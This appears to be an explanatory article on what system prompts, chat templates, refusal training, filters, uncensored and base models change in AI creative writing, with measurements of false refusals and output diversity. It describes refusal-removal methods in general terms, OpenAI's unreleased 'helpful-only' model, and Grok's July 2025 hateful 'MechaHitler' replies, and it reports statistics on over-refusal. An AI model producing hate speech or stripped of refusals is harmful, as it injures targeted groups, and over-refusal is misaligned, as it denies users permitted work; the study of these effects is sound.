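# What Changes When System Prompts and Safety Filters Are Removed from Language Models in Creative Work

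## The parts that shape a chatbot's output

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting how a passage continues, one small piece at a time. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a language model and several other parts, some of which steer or restrict what the reader sees. One of these is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places before the user's first message. "Safety filter" is a looser term that covers both the training that teaches a model to decline some requests and the separate programs that check text on its way in or out. Some people who write fiction with language models prefer local models, whose weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) they download and run on their own machines. Many of them believe that removing the system prompt or the safety training frees a model's creativity, or shows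 what the model is really like.

That opinion conflates several changes, which are easier to separate with an example. Suppose a user of a hosted chatbot asks for a short story about a murderer, told in the murderer's voice.

### From the request to the reply

The model receives the company's system prompt, which can be long, before the user's sentence. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), published by Claude's maker, Anthropic, covers products, politics, medicine, tone and much else. Under one line that applies directly to the murder story, Claude is "happy to write creative content involving fictional characters" but avoids content about real, named public figures, so the killer can be invented but can't be a real politician. Other lines call for short, direct sentences and no cursing unless the user asks for it or curses a lot. These style rules could matter as much to a murderer's voice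 as any rule about subject.

The published text is also incomplete. The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude about a rule that he could not find in it. Claude answered that the core prompt is followed by further blocks for features such as memory, web search and file creation whenever those features are switched on. A model's account of its own input can be wrong, but Willison concluded that crucial parts remain unpublished.

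Next, software uses a chat template to join the system prompt and the user's request into one string of text, with special markers that show where each turn begins and whose turn it is. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which the system turn tells the chatbot to talk like a pirate, the user turn asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, and the string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues the string, and the continuation is the reply. Formats differ between companies. The one in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two models that anyone can download, has five roles (system, developer, user, assistant and tool) and separate channels for the model's reasoning and its final answer. Chat templates may also make replies less varied, according to work that Karouzos,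 Tan and Aletras (2026) cite in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

The string now passes through the weights. Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the string and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces a marker that ends the turn.

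A setting called temperature changes how likely the model is to pick each token. If the model gives token $i$ the raw score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ its probability is proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$. Suppose the murderer's story has reached "Afterwards I washed the", and at temperature 1 the candidates are "knife" at 60 per cent, "floor" at 30 and "dishes" at 10. At temperature 0.5, "knife" rises to about 78 per cent and "dishes" falls to about 2. At temperature 2, the three are at about 47, 33 and 19. The model picks its most likely tokens more often at low temperatures and unlikely ones more often at high temperatures, but temperature never changes the order of the candidates. Many programs also exclude the least likely tokens. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 and kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95 per cent of the probability.

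Hosted services often also have an external filter. This is a separate program, commonly a classifier, that examines the request, the reply or both. It may block text or act in other ways. Anthropic says it routes queries on some topics, including cybersecurity, from its Fable models to a different model, Claude Opus 5. It says this happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average and sometimes affects harmless requests. Anthropic may also send the model a reminder or warning when a classifier fires. One of its reminders, meant to keep instructions in force over a long conversation, is added to the end of the user's message.

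When a chatbot apologizes instead of writing a requested story, the system prompt may have prohibited the story, training may have made the model likely to refuse, or an external filter may have blocked the response. Any of these can cause a false refusal, meaning the refusal of a harmless request, and the wording of the apology may not show which one was responsible.

### What training puts into the weights

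Training begins with pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. The result is a base model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, divides this work into pretraining proper, "midtraining" and an extension to longer texts. Karouzos and colleagues report 6 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 100 billion of midtraining text for the version with 7 billion weights.

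A base model continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert shows Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model from the same Llama family, answers in two sentences and stops. A base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Similarly, it might follow the request for a murderer's story with a second writing exercise. A writer who wants fiction from a base model does better to type the story's opening lines and let the model continue.

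Post-training turns the base model into an assistant model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers formatted with the chat template. The model still learns by next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. In an exercise from Lambert, a base model of about a billion weights rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers before training. After a few hundred steps, it gives concise answers and ends them properly.

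Preference training then uses pairs of answers to the same request, where a person or another model has preferred one answer to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. An older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to score answers as the judges would, then uses those scores to train the language model. Lambert describes this part of post-training as largely a matter of style, such as warmth, length, formatting and other qualities that are easier to recognise than to define. Style matters a great deal in a story. If the judges tend to like tidy endings, the model becomes more likely to write them.

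In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own outputs, a scoring method rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). This doesn't work for writing such as a murderer's monologue, which has no correct answer to check. The three training stages can differ a lot in scale. Tülu 3, for example, used roughly a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and ten thousand RLVR prompts.

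Developers do not all follow that order. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares OLMo 2, which went through SFT, DPO and then RL, with Apertus 1.5, which had RL before DPO and a final alignment stage after DPO. One branch of Olmo 3 was trained with RL directly on the base model, without SFT or DPO. Lambert reports that in some newer recipes, developers train several specialist models and then train one final model to reproduce all their skills. "Post-trained" therefore covers a range of related procedures, and a result from one model may not carry over to another.

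Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline requests. Developers can include examples of refusals in any post-training stage, so it need not be a separate one. OpenAI taught gpt-oss to refuse a wide range of content through deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. OpenAI had already filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining text. Removing the refusals later does not teach the model what this filtering kept it from learning.

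### Four things that people call unfiltered

"Unfiltered" may mean that any one of these parts is missing.

| Called "unfiltered" | What it lacks | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant model with no system prompt | The standing instructions | All of its post-training, refusals included; the chat template; any external filter |
| Assistant model without the product's external filters | The programs that block, replace or reroute text | All of its post-training, refusals included; a system prompt, if someone writes one |
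| Uncensored model | Most of its refusals | The chat format and much of the assistant's manner and style |
| Base model | All post-training, and with it the refusals, the assistant persona and reliable turn-taking | What it learned from the text its developer chose |

Someone who downloads an assistant model and leaves the system prompt empty has removed the instructions and the company's external filters, but not the refusal training, which is built into the downloaded weights. An empty system prompt may make a refusal more or less likely, because the model's output depends on its whole input, but it cannot undo the training. If the local model writes the murderer's story after the hosted chatbot declined, the missing instructions or filters may explain the difference, and the local model may still refuse other requests.

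In its gpt-oss model card, OpenAI says the models follow its safety policies by default, but warns that developers may need to add their own safeguards to match the system-level protections in its products. Refusal training in the downloadable weights evidently works, though not reliably. On OpenAI's standard set of disallowed requests, graders passed at least 96 per cent of the larger model's replies in every category, and at least 94 per cent of the smaller one's. On a harder set designed to resemble long real conversations, the lowest category pass rate was 69 per cent for the larger model and 66 per cent for the smaller.

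Even a system prompt's authority comes from the model's weights, since the model receives the prompt as text at the start of its input. OpenAI gathered examples in which system, developer and user messages conflicted, and trained gpt-oss to put the system message first. The training only partly worked. In one test, where users tried to make the model say something the system message forbade, the larger gpt-oss model followed the system message 78 per cent of the time. A base model has had no such training, so it treats a system prompt as the beginning of a document.

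Removing a filter on a hosted service can likewise leave the model's weights unchanged. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as separate products that share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safety measures for biology and cybersecurity.

An uncensored model differs from all of these because somebody has changed the weights. Some makers retrain an assistant model on compliant answers. Others edit the weights directly, which gives a refusal-removed model. Hobbyists share many of both kinds online, but companies make them too. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a further round of RL that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, to find out what a determined misuser could do with it. The company calls a model trained this way "helpful-only" and did not release this one. It was still an assistant, and OpenAI chose a training method meant to preserve its way of reasoning. An uncensored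 model's prose can therefore keep every habit that SFT and preference training gave it. If its murderer is oddly polite, or oddly ready to learn a lesson, the cause may be the remaining post-training rather than leftover censorship.

A base model also lacks those habits, so comparing it with an assistant model is a poor test of what refusals do. The two differ in style, chat format and assistant persona as well as in refusals.

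### What a tendency is

Claims about what a model is "really like" are claims about its tendencies, and the word needs a definition. Lambert's book uses the technical term policy for a probability distribution over possible completions given a prompt, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $\theta$ the weights. A tendency, in the sense used from here on, is such a distribution. It follows from the token-by-token procedure, because the probability of a whole story is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

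$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written.

A single transcript therefore shows only one of the outputs a model could produce. If a model refuses the murder story in 3 runs out of 100, a screenshot of a refusal and a screenshot of a story are both authentic, but neither shows how often the model refuses. The conditions also include sampling settings, since the same weights produce different text at temperature 0.5 and at temperature 2, and external filters when the claim is about what readers of a product see.

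Another consequence is that every tendency is relative to an input, and "no prompt" is also an input. A base model with nothing to continue usually still receives a marker for the beginning of a text. An assistant model with nothing to answer may receive a template with an empty user turn, and perhaps a default system prompt that the user never sees (OpenAI's card mentions one for gpt-oss). Each of these inputs has its own distribution of outputs, so removing the system prompt replaces one condition with another. The lack of instructions does not establish whether the new condition is more revealing than the old one.

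### Measuring how much stories differ

Output diversity is the degree to which a model's answers to the same request differ. Writers who complain that a chatbot always tells the same story are describing low output diversity. To measure diversity, researchers generate several outputs from one prompt and run each through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compare the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

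The simplest measure is the mean pairwise distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity, averaged over every pair. Among $n$ stories there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of stories $i$ and $j$, the measure that Karouzos and colleagues use is

$$D = \frac{\sum_{i<j} (1 - s_{ij})}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Two murder stories with a similarity of 0.5 have a distance of 0.5.

The Vendi Score answers a slightly different question, namely how many distinct stories there effectively are. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took the idea from ecology, where a population divided evenly among $n$ species has a diversity of $n$ and an uneven one has less. Their method puts the similarities of all $n$ outputs in a table $K$, with 1s on the diagonal, and divides it by $n$. The eigenvalues of the result, $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$, are never negative and add up to 1.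 They act like the shares of species in a population, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

For the two stories, the table has 1s on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Dividing it by two gives 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere, with eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25. Their entropy is about 0.56, and $e^{0.56}$ is about 1.75, so the pair counts as about 1.75 stories. Identical stories would score 1 and completely dissimilar ones 2. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a survey and benchmark of such measures, gives the same limits for any set, from 1 to the number of items.

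The two measures can disagree. If a set of sixteen stories consists of eight copies each of two unrelated stories, its Vendi Score is 2 and its mean distance is 0.53, because a little over half of the pairs contain both stories. Sixteen different stories with a similarity of 0.47 between every pair have the same mean distance but a Vendi Score of 7.7. The mean distance therefore does not distinguish a model with two plots from a model with many loosely related ones. Friedman and Dieng also object that it rises more slowly as variety grows. Going from two unrelated plots to four raises it from 0.53 to 0.80, and going from eight to sixteen raises it only from 0.93 to 1, while the Vendi Score doubles in both cases.

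Scores for actual stories fall well inside these limits. Karouzos and colleagues sampled sixteen stories for each of 500 writing prompts. The Olmo 3 base model's stories had a mean distance of 0.54 and a Vendi Score of 6.9, compared with about 0.20 and 2.6 for those of the finished assistant models.

Both measures depend on what the embedding model picks up. A model that responds mainly to subject matter will treat a cold confession and a frantic one as very similar if they describe the same crime. Neither measure accounts for quality. Sixteen pages of unrelated nonsense could outscore sixteen good stories, so Friedman and Dieng advise using their score together with a measure of quality.

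## What a system prompt changes and what happens without one

The system prompt is the easiest layer to remove. Removing it doesn't change the model's weights, so any lasting difference in the stories must come from the change in input.

The probability that a model gives response $y$ to request $x$ is $\pi_\theta(y \mid s, x)$ with a system prompt $s$ and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ without one. The prompt stays in the model's context as it writes, so an instruction to write short sentences can still affect the five-hundredth word of the murderer's story.

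Post-training teaches a model to give the system prompt priority over user messages, but models such as gpt-oss learn this imperfectly. To improve on this, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected prompts that people had written for real assistants and generated user messages that fitted or conflicted with their rules. One prompt casts the model as Carlos the Duck, who may answer only with quacks and descriptions of what he is doing. In one conflicting message, the user commands Carlos to speak English, and a model that has learned the priority well will still answer as the system prompt requires.

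Models can also lose track of their instructions when nobody is challenging them. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a text adventure game and added between 1 and 20 if-then rules, each requiring particular text under particular conditions. The five models they tested, from OpenAI and DeepSeek, followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates fell towards zero as more were added. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, a rule in the prompt may not affect the story, and deleting one that the model was ignoring will change little.

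### What companies put in their prompts

Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, found that leaked system prompts consist mostly of instructions for operating software. They merged four public collections into a set of 407 prompts from 62 vendors, then used a program to split the prompts into paragraph-sized blocks and assign each block one purpose based on its vocabulary. About 58 per cent of the words were in blocks about tools and protocols, such as instructions for searching the web or editing files. Formatting and style accounted for 12.4 per cent, safety policy for 5.4 per cent and identity or persona for 2.9 per cent. Among lines with emphatic markers such as NEVER or CRITICAL, 639 concerned tool use and 56 concerned harmful content.

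These figures are rough. Patsakis and colleagues checked 48 blocks and found that the program had labelled 35 correctly. It was right about only four of the six blocks it had labelled as tool instructions and four of the six it had labelled as safety policy. Most of the documents are leaks or reconstructions of unknown accuracy. Word counts are also a poor guide to how much an instruction affects a chatbot's behaviour, because one sentence can determine whether it refuses.

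Anthropic publishes some of its prompts, so Patsakis and colleagues could compare official and leaked versions for five Claude models. The official texts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Safety policy made up 34.5 per cent of the official texts and 8.9 per cent of the leaked ones. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 1,100 words of safety policy in an official text and 1,800 in a leaked one. Its share is smaller in the leaked texts because tool instructions grow from about 500 words to more than 11,000. A reader who sees only the published prompt will therefore overestimate the share of the full prompt devoted to safety.

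Removing such a prompt takes away much that is unrelated to censorship, including style guidance and information. The style guidance isn't always consistent, since 286 of the 407 prompts contain both language that favours brevity and language that favours thoroughness. An example of the information is a notice, reproduced by Willison, in the system prompt of Claude Opus 5 about events in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended access to two of its models. The events came after the model's training data ended, so without the notice or a web search it would have no record of them.

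As with gpt-oss, leaving the system prompt field blank may not produce a blank prompt. In *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, yuchenlin complained that an updated chat template for one of Meta's Llama models had begun to insert a system message giving the model's knowledge cutoff and the current date. That is unlikely to ruin a story, but anyone comparing results with and without a system prompt should inspect the final string that reaches the model.

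### More refusals without better judgement

Suppose a chatbot with a cautious system prompt refuses to write a murder story, and the same model writes it when the prompt is removed. The prompt may have made the model worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or it may have left that ability unchanged and made the model more likely to refuse both. Counting refusals of harmless requests cannot show which happened. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) used three sets of harmless requests to test prompts that ranked safety above helpfulness. The prompts increased false refusals, though never to 100 per cent. They might also have increased correct refusals of harmful requests.

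Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Here an unsafe request is the signal and a refusal is the positive response. The hit rate $H$ is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate $FA$ is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The two measures are

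$$d' = z(H) - z(FA)$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 1.28 and 10 per cent becomes −1.28. Discriminability, $d'$, is higher when refusals better distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones. The criterion, $c$, measures reluctance to refuse, so a lower value means the model refuses more readily.

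A model that refuses 90 per cent of unsafe requests and 10 per cent of safe ones has a $d'$ of 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 and a $c$ of 0. If it refuses 80 per cent and 5 per cent instead, $d'$ is 0.842 + 1.645 = 2.49 and $c$ is 0.40. The similar $d'$ means the model separates the two kinds of request almost as well as before, while the higher $c$ means it refuses less readily. False refusals have halved, which a novelist would notice, but the share of unsafe requests that get through has doubled from 10 to 20 per cent.

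Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight families of system prompt, each setting a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. They wrote each family at three levels of clarity: vague, explicit, and explicit with a fallback for uncertain cases. Three wordings at each level made 72 prompts, and they added a condition with no system message. To analyze refusals, they gave 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests to ten models that anyone can download, under these conditions.

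The table gives each factor's effect as partial eta squared, the share of the variation the factor explains after excluding what the other factors explain.

| Factor | Effect on criterion ($c$) | Effect on discriminability ($d'$) |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answered | 0.942 | 0.914 |
| Prompt family | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Prompt clarity | 0.188 | 0.014 (not statistically significant) |

The average criterion was 0.553 under prompts to answer and 0.302 under prompts to refuse, and it was lower under prompts to refuse in all 13 models. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, this difference would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74 to 82 per cent and refusals of safe requests from about 4 to 7 per cent. The change is modest overall, but it would be larger for someone whose harmless requests often fall near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

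Clearer prompts also made models more likely to refuse. The average criterion fell from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for explicit ones with a fallback, even though some of the fallback prompts warned against refusing harmless analysis. Discriminability ($d'$) barely changed. It differed somewhat by prompt family, averaging 2.46 under prompts to answer and 2.25 under prompts to rely on evidence, but the direction of such differences varied between models. Differences between the models themselves were much larger, with $d'$ ranging from 0.98 to 3.02 among the ten that answered the full set of requests. A writer who keeps getting false refusals may therefore gain more from changing models than from rewriting the prompt.

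There is less evidence for the most capable systems. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 of the requests in this analysis. All 13 models had 28 requests in common, and eight of those were unsafe, so changing one answer to an unsafe request moves a model's hit rate under a given prompt by 12.5 percentage points. Prompt family still had a larger effect on the criterion (0.215) than on discriminability (0.060) across those 28 requests, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any frontier model's individual score.

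A small language model sorted the replies without seeing the requests. One human rater agreed with its final labels on 72 of 105 replies, including 18 of 21 outright refusals but only 5 of 27 replies that held something back and offered a safe alternative. The signal detection analysis counts everything except an outright refusal as a non-refusal, so toning down the murder in a story would not affect these numbers.

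Gupta and Tanwisuth also tested models with no system prompt, but they do not report separate refusal rates for that condition. They included it, where available, in each model's average $d'$ and left it out of the statistical tests because a missing prompt has no level of clarity. Their results therefore show only what happens when one prompt replaces another. A blank prompt might behave like an instruction to answer directly, or it might leave a cautious model as cautious as before.

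### Changes inside the model

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) used models without a system prompt as their baseline, but they looked mainly at the models' internal activity. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Usama and Chang gave 17 assistant models 100 general queries, some of them creative, and compared the activations for each query with and without each of 20 short system prompts.

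Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of relationships among the tokens. Let $X$ be a table of one layer's activations without the prompt, with a row for each token, and let $Y$ be the matching table with the prompt. After shifting each column so that its average is zero,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

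where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result is 1 when the tokens keep the same relationships to one another and 0 when nothing of the pattern remains.

CKA ignores rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale. For example, suppose a layer has just one number per token, and three tokens have the values −1, 0 and 1. If a prompt changes them to −1, 1 and 0, swapping the second and third values, the CKA between the old and new values is 0.25. If it changes them to 1, 0 and −1, the CKA is 1, because the new pattern is a mirror image of the old one. Doubling every value would also give a CKA of 1.

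Usama and Chang counted a layer as altered when its average CKA fell below 0.95. Across the 14 smaller models, persona prompts altered 50.3 per cent of layers on average and format prompts 44.5 per cent. Safety prompts altered 7.3 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 4.9 per cent for minimal prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant." The gap between persona and safety prompts persisted in larger models. In Llama 3.1 70B, persona prompts altered 81.5 per cent of layers and safety prompts 9.1 per cent. Prompt length doesn't explain this gap, since the persona prompts were slightly shorter on average than the safety prompts.

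The persona result is probably more useful for fiction. An instruction to be a Shakespearean actor and reply in iambic pentameter altered 61.2 per cent of layers, while one to be a kindergarten teacher and explain things simply altered 36.2 per cent. Voices further from the assistant's usual one seem to change more of the network's activity. A writer who clears a system prompt to remove a safety rule may lose much more by deleting the line that set the narrator's voice.

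Usama and Chang plotted CKA layer by layer for a prompt that began "You have no restrictions" and for three restrictive safety prompts. The permissive and restrictive profiles had an average correlation of 0.997 across the smaller models, and 0.998 in each of two models with 70 billion weights or more. Usama and Chang concluded that restriction and permission are "computationally indistinguishable" at the level of representations.

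The measurements don't support such a strong conclusion. Each profile records how far a prompt moves the activations from the no-prompt baseline but not in which direction, so two prompts that push activations in opposite directions could produce identical profiles. A high correlation is even weaker evidence than identical profiles, because it requires only that the profiles rise and fall together. A safer reading is that both kinds of prompt disturb the general pattern very little, and at roughly the same layers.

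Usama and Chang also trained simple classifiers to identify the category of a prompt from the activations. These were right 97.8 per cent of the time on average, against 21 per cent by chance, so information about the prompt was present throughout the network. However, the permissive prompt belonged to the safety category, so the classifiers never had to tell permission from restriction. (The 7.3 per cent figure includes the permissive prompt for the same reason.)

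Refusals can change a lot even when CKA changes little. Usama and Chang cite earlier work which found that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations, the same kind of direction that makers of some refusal-removed models edit out of the weights. A prompt could push a model along that direction without much disturbing the relationships among tokens. Usama and Chang's queries were also general, which gave a safety prompt little to act on. To check that the altered layers influenced the output, they replaced activations on coding tasks and measured how much of each reply was code. That is decent evidence about format, but it doesn't show that safety prompts are weak. Gupta and Tanwisuth, who used unsafe requests, found that every model refused more readily when the prompt made refusal the priority.

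### Llama 2's default prompt

Companies sometimes change a system prompt without changing the model's weights, which serves as a rough experiment on a real product. An early case involved Llama 2, a family of downloadable models that Meta released in 2023 with a default system prompt for the chat versions. clayp's *Further update with slight improvements to the prompt template*, an edit to a Hugging Face model page, preserves the wording. The prompt called for a "helpful, respectful and honest assistant" whose answers contained nothing "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal" and were "socially unbiased and positive in nature". Read literally, these instructions leave little room for a murderer's confession, because it is hard to write one without unethical content and even harder to make it positive.

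Users reported false refusals. Later in 2023, Meta recommended that developers stop using the system prompt by default, and cited overly broad instructions to be cautious as one cause of such refusals. It kept the prompt available for experiments and advised developers to keep using separate safety classifiers.

Removing the prompt left the model's weights unchanged, so this isolates the prompt's effect quite well. Meta reported that false refusals should fall, but it gave no refusal rates and did not say whether the model also became more likely to comply with harmful requests. The recommendation is evidence that a badly written prompt can cause false refusals on its own. Llama 2 may still have produced some without the prompt, since its refusal training remained.

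Meta's later advice complicates any general rule in favour of blank prompts. In the discussion under pcuenq's *Update chat template*, a member of Meta's Llama team still advised against a system prompt for Llama 3.2 models unless it specified tools. But for Llama 4, Meta's documentation, as reposted in *Suggested System Prompt*, recommended a good system prompt to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language. Meta had earlier removed a prompt for much the same purpose. The suggested text describes a confident conversationalist who can switch between humour, empathy and other tones. The prompt's content and the model receiving it evidently matter more than whether there is a prompt at all.

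### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, underwent the opposite kind of change when extra instructions reached the working product by mistake. Grok replies to posts on the social network X when users mention it. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that on July 8, 2025, Grok wrote antisemitic replies, praised Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler".

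xAI's explanation, reposted in full in *Groks instructies*, begins with a software update at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7. The update added a set of outdated instructions to the bot's input, and they stayed there for 16 hours. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model and that no other service using a Grok model was affected. Its engineers then ran ablations, which means that they took parts of the instructions away to see which ones mattered. They identified three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two directed it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply as a human would and keep the exchange engaging.

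According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its usual values and reinforce whatever leanings were already in a thread, including hate speech. The two instructions to match tone don't mention politics or offence, and similar ones would be unremarkable in a role-play prompt. Their effect depends on the thread, so a model that stays friendly in a friendly thread may turn hateful in a hateful one. Since the weights stayed the same, the case shows the effect of changing only the input. It doesn't show that the added lines would produce extremist text in every setting, or that they uncovered an extremist model underneath.

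xAI's account leaves some doubt about which text was responsible. Over the preceding holiday weekend the company had also changed Grok's published instructions, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported. The new text said that the bot should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That line isn't among the accidental additions that xAI listed. The two changes may have worked together, and xAI did not publish the ablation results that could settle the matter.

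Text from other sources can also enter the input. In a separate statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said that when a user asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname, the model searched the internet because it had none, and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI responded by adjusting the prompts. A system prompt can thus influence a reply indirectly, by affecting what else the model reads before it answers.

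In a more controlled comparison, New York Times reporters used Grok's developer interface to ask the model 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By the July 11 version, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). xAI could change many answers by editing a few lines, but not always in the direction Musk wanted.

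The reporters also tried a business version called "Unprompted Grok", which runs without the editorial instructions that xAI uses on X. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This supports The Decoder's view that the slant on X came from xAI's prompts. It is weaker evidence of how the underlying model behaves before post-training, because the business version is still an assistant model and its neutrality may come from that training.

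## Chat formatting and instructions to be creative

A request for unusual uses of a fork is harmless, so refusals cannot explain any change in a model's answers when someone rewrites the system prompt or removes the chat template. In most tests on tasks like this, a single instruction to be creative has had a modest effect on variety. Removing the template has had a larger effect, although some of the extra variety may come from text that strays from the task.

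### System prompts that ask for creativity

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave the alternative uses task to 102 people and seven assistant models from different companies, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. In this psychological test, respondents list as many creative uses as they can for an everyday object, in this case a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. A use scored higher for originality the further its embedding was from the object's. To measure variability, Wenger and Kenett turned each respondent's whole list into one embedding and averaged the distances between respondents. This measure compares GPT-4o's list with Gemini's, so it doesn't show how much GPT-4o would vary from one run to the next.

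They then varied the system prompt. The baseline was "You are a helpful assistant." A "more creative" prompt asked for "imaginative, outside-the-box thinking", and a "very creative" one added that there would be a creativity assessment, with $200 for the highest score. A "not creative" prompt described a robot whose answers are always "unoriginal, bland, and soulless".

| Respondents | Originality | Variability |
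|---|---|---|
| People | 0.695 | 0.738 |
| Models, baseline prompt | 0.711 | 0.459 |
| Models, "more creative" | 0.733 | 0.503 |
| Models, "very creative" | 0.754 | 0.576 |
| Models, "not creative" | 0.702 | 0.492 |

Wenger and Kenett call the gains slight, which is fair for originality. For variability, the strongest prompt closed about two fifths of the gap between models and people, but the models' lists still resembled one another much more than the people's did.

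Even the "not creative" prompt raised variability by 0.033, three quarters of the gain from the "more creative" prompt, so part of that gain may come from replacing the stock prompt with almost anything else. Wenger and Kenett didn't test a blank system prompt. The originality score is also sensitive to format. When they asked for "short sentences or phrases" in an earlier version of the test, the models averaged 0.744. When they reworded the request to allow single words, the average fell to 0.711, a bigger change in originality than the "more creative" prompt produced.

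### Prompt, model and chance

A writer who edits a prompt and gets a better answer can't tell from one try whether the improvement came from the edit or from random sampling. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by running ten prompts 100 times each on 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They put the instructions in the user's message and added no system prompt of their own.

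All ten prompts asked for uses of a plastic bottle. One was the plain request. Five each added a strategy: an example answer, hints to think across fields such as art and survival, a warning against generic ideas, an instruction to reason step by step, or a persona ("the most creative person on the planet"). The other four each made a small change, which was a paraphrase, a ban on titles and colons, a new order of information, or typing errors.

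An automated scorer rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and a reply's score was the average over its ideas. Haase and colleagues modelled the score of model $m$ on run $r$ of prompt $p$ as

$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \epsilon_{mpr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the model's effect and $\beta_p$ is the prompt's effect. The term $(\alpha\beta)_{mp}$ accounts for prompts that suit some models better than others, and $\epsilon_{mpr}$ is the remaining variation between replies from the same model to the same prompt. They fitted the same kind of statistical model to fluency, the number of ideas in a reply.

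| Source of variation | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Match between model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs of the same model and prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

For originality, the prompt mattered nearly as much as the model. Changing the prompt had about 1.9 times the effect of rerunning the same one, measured in standard deviations. The persona, the hints and the warning against generic ideas raised scores, while the example, the step-by-step instruction and the small changes did little. The persona's effect depended heavily on the model. It helped Gemma 3 27B a great deal but Llama 3.3 70B only slightly. Grok 4.1 ranked first with the persona but as low as eleventh with other prompts.

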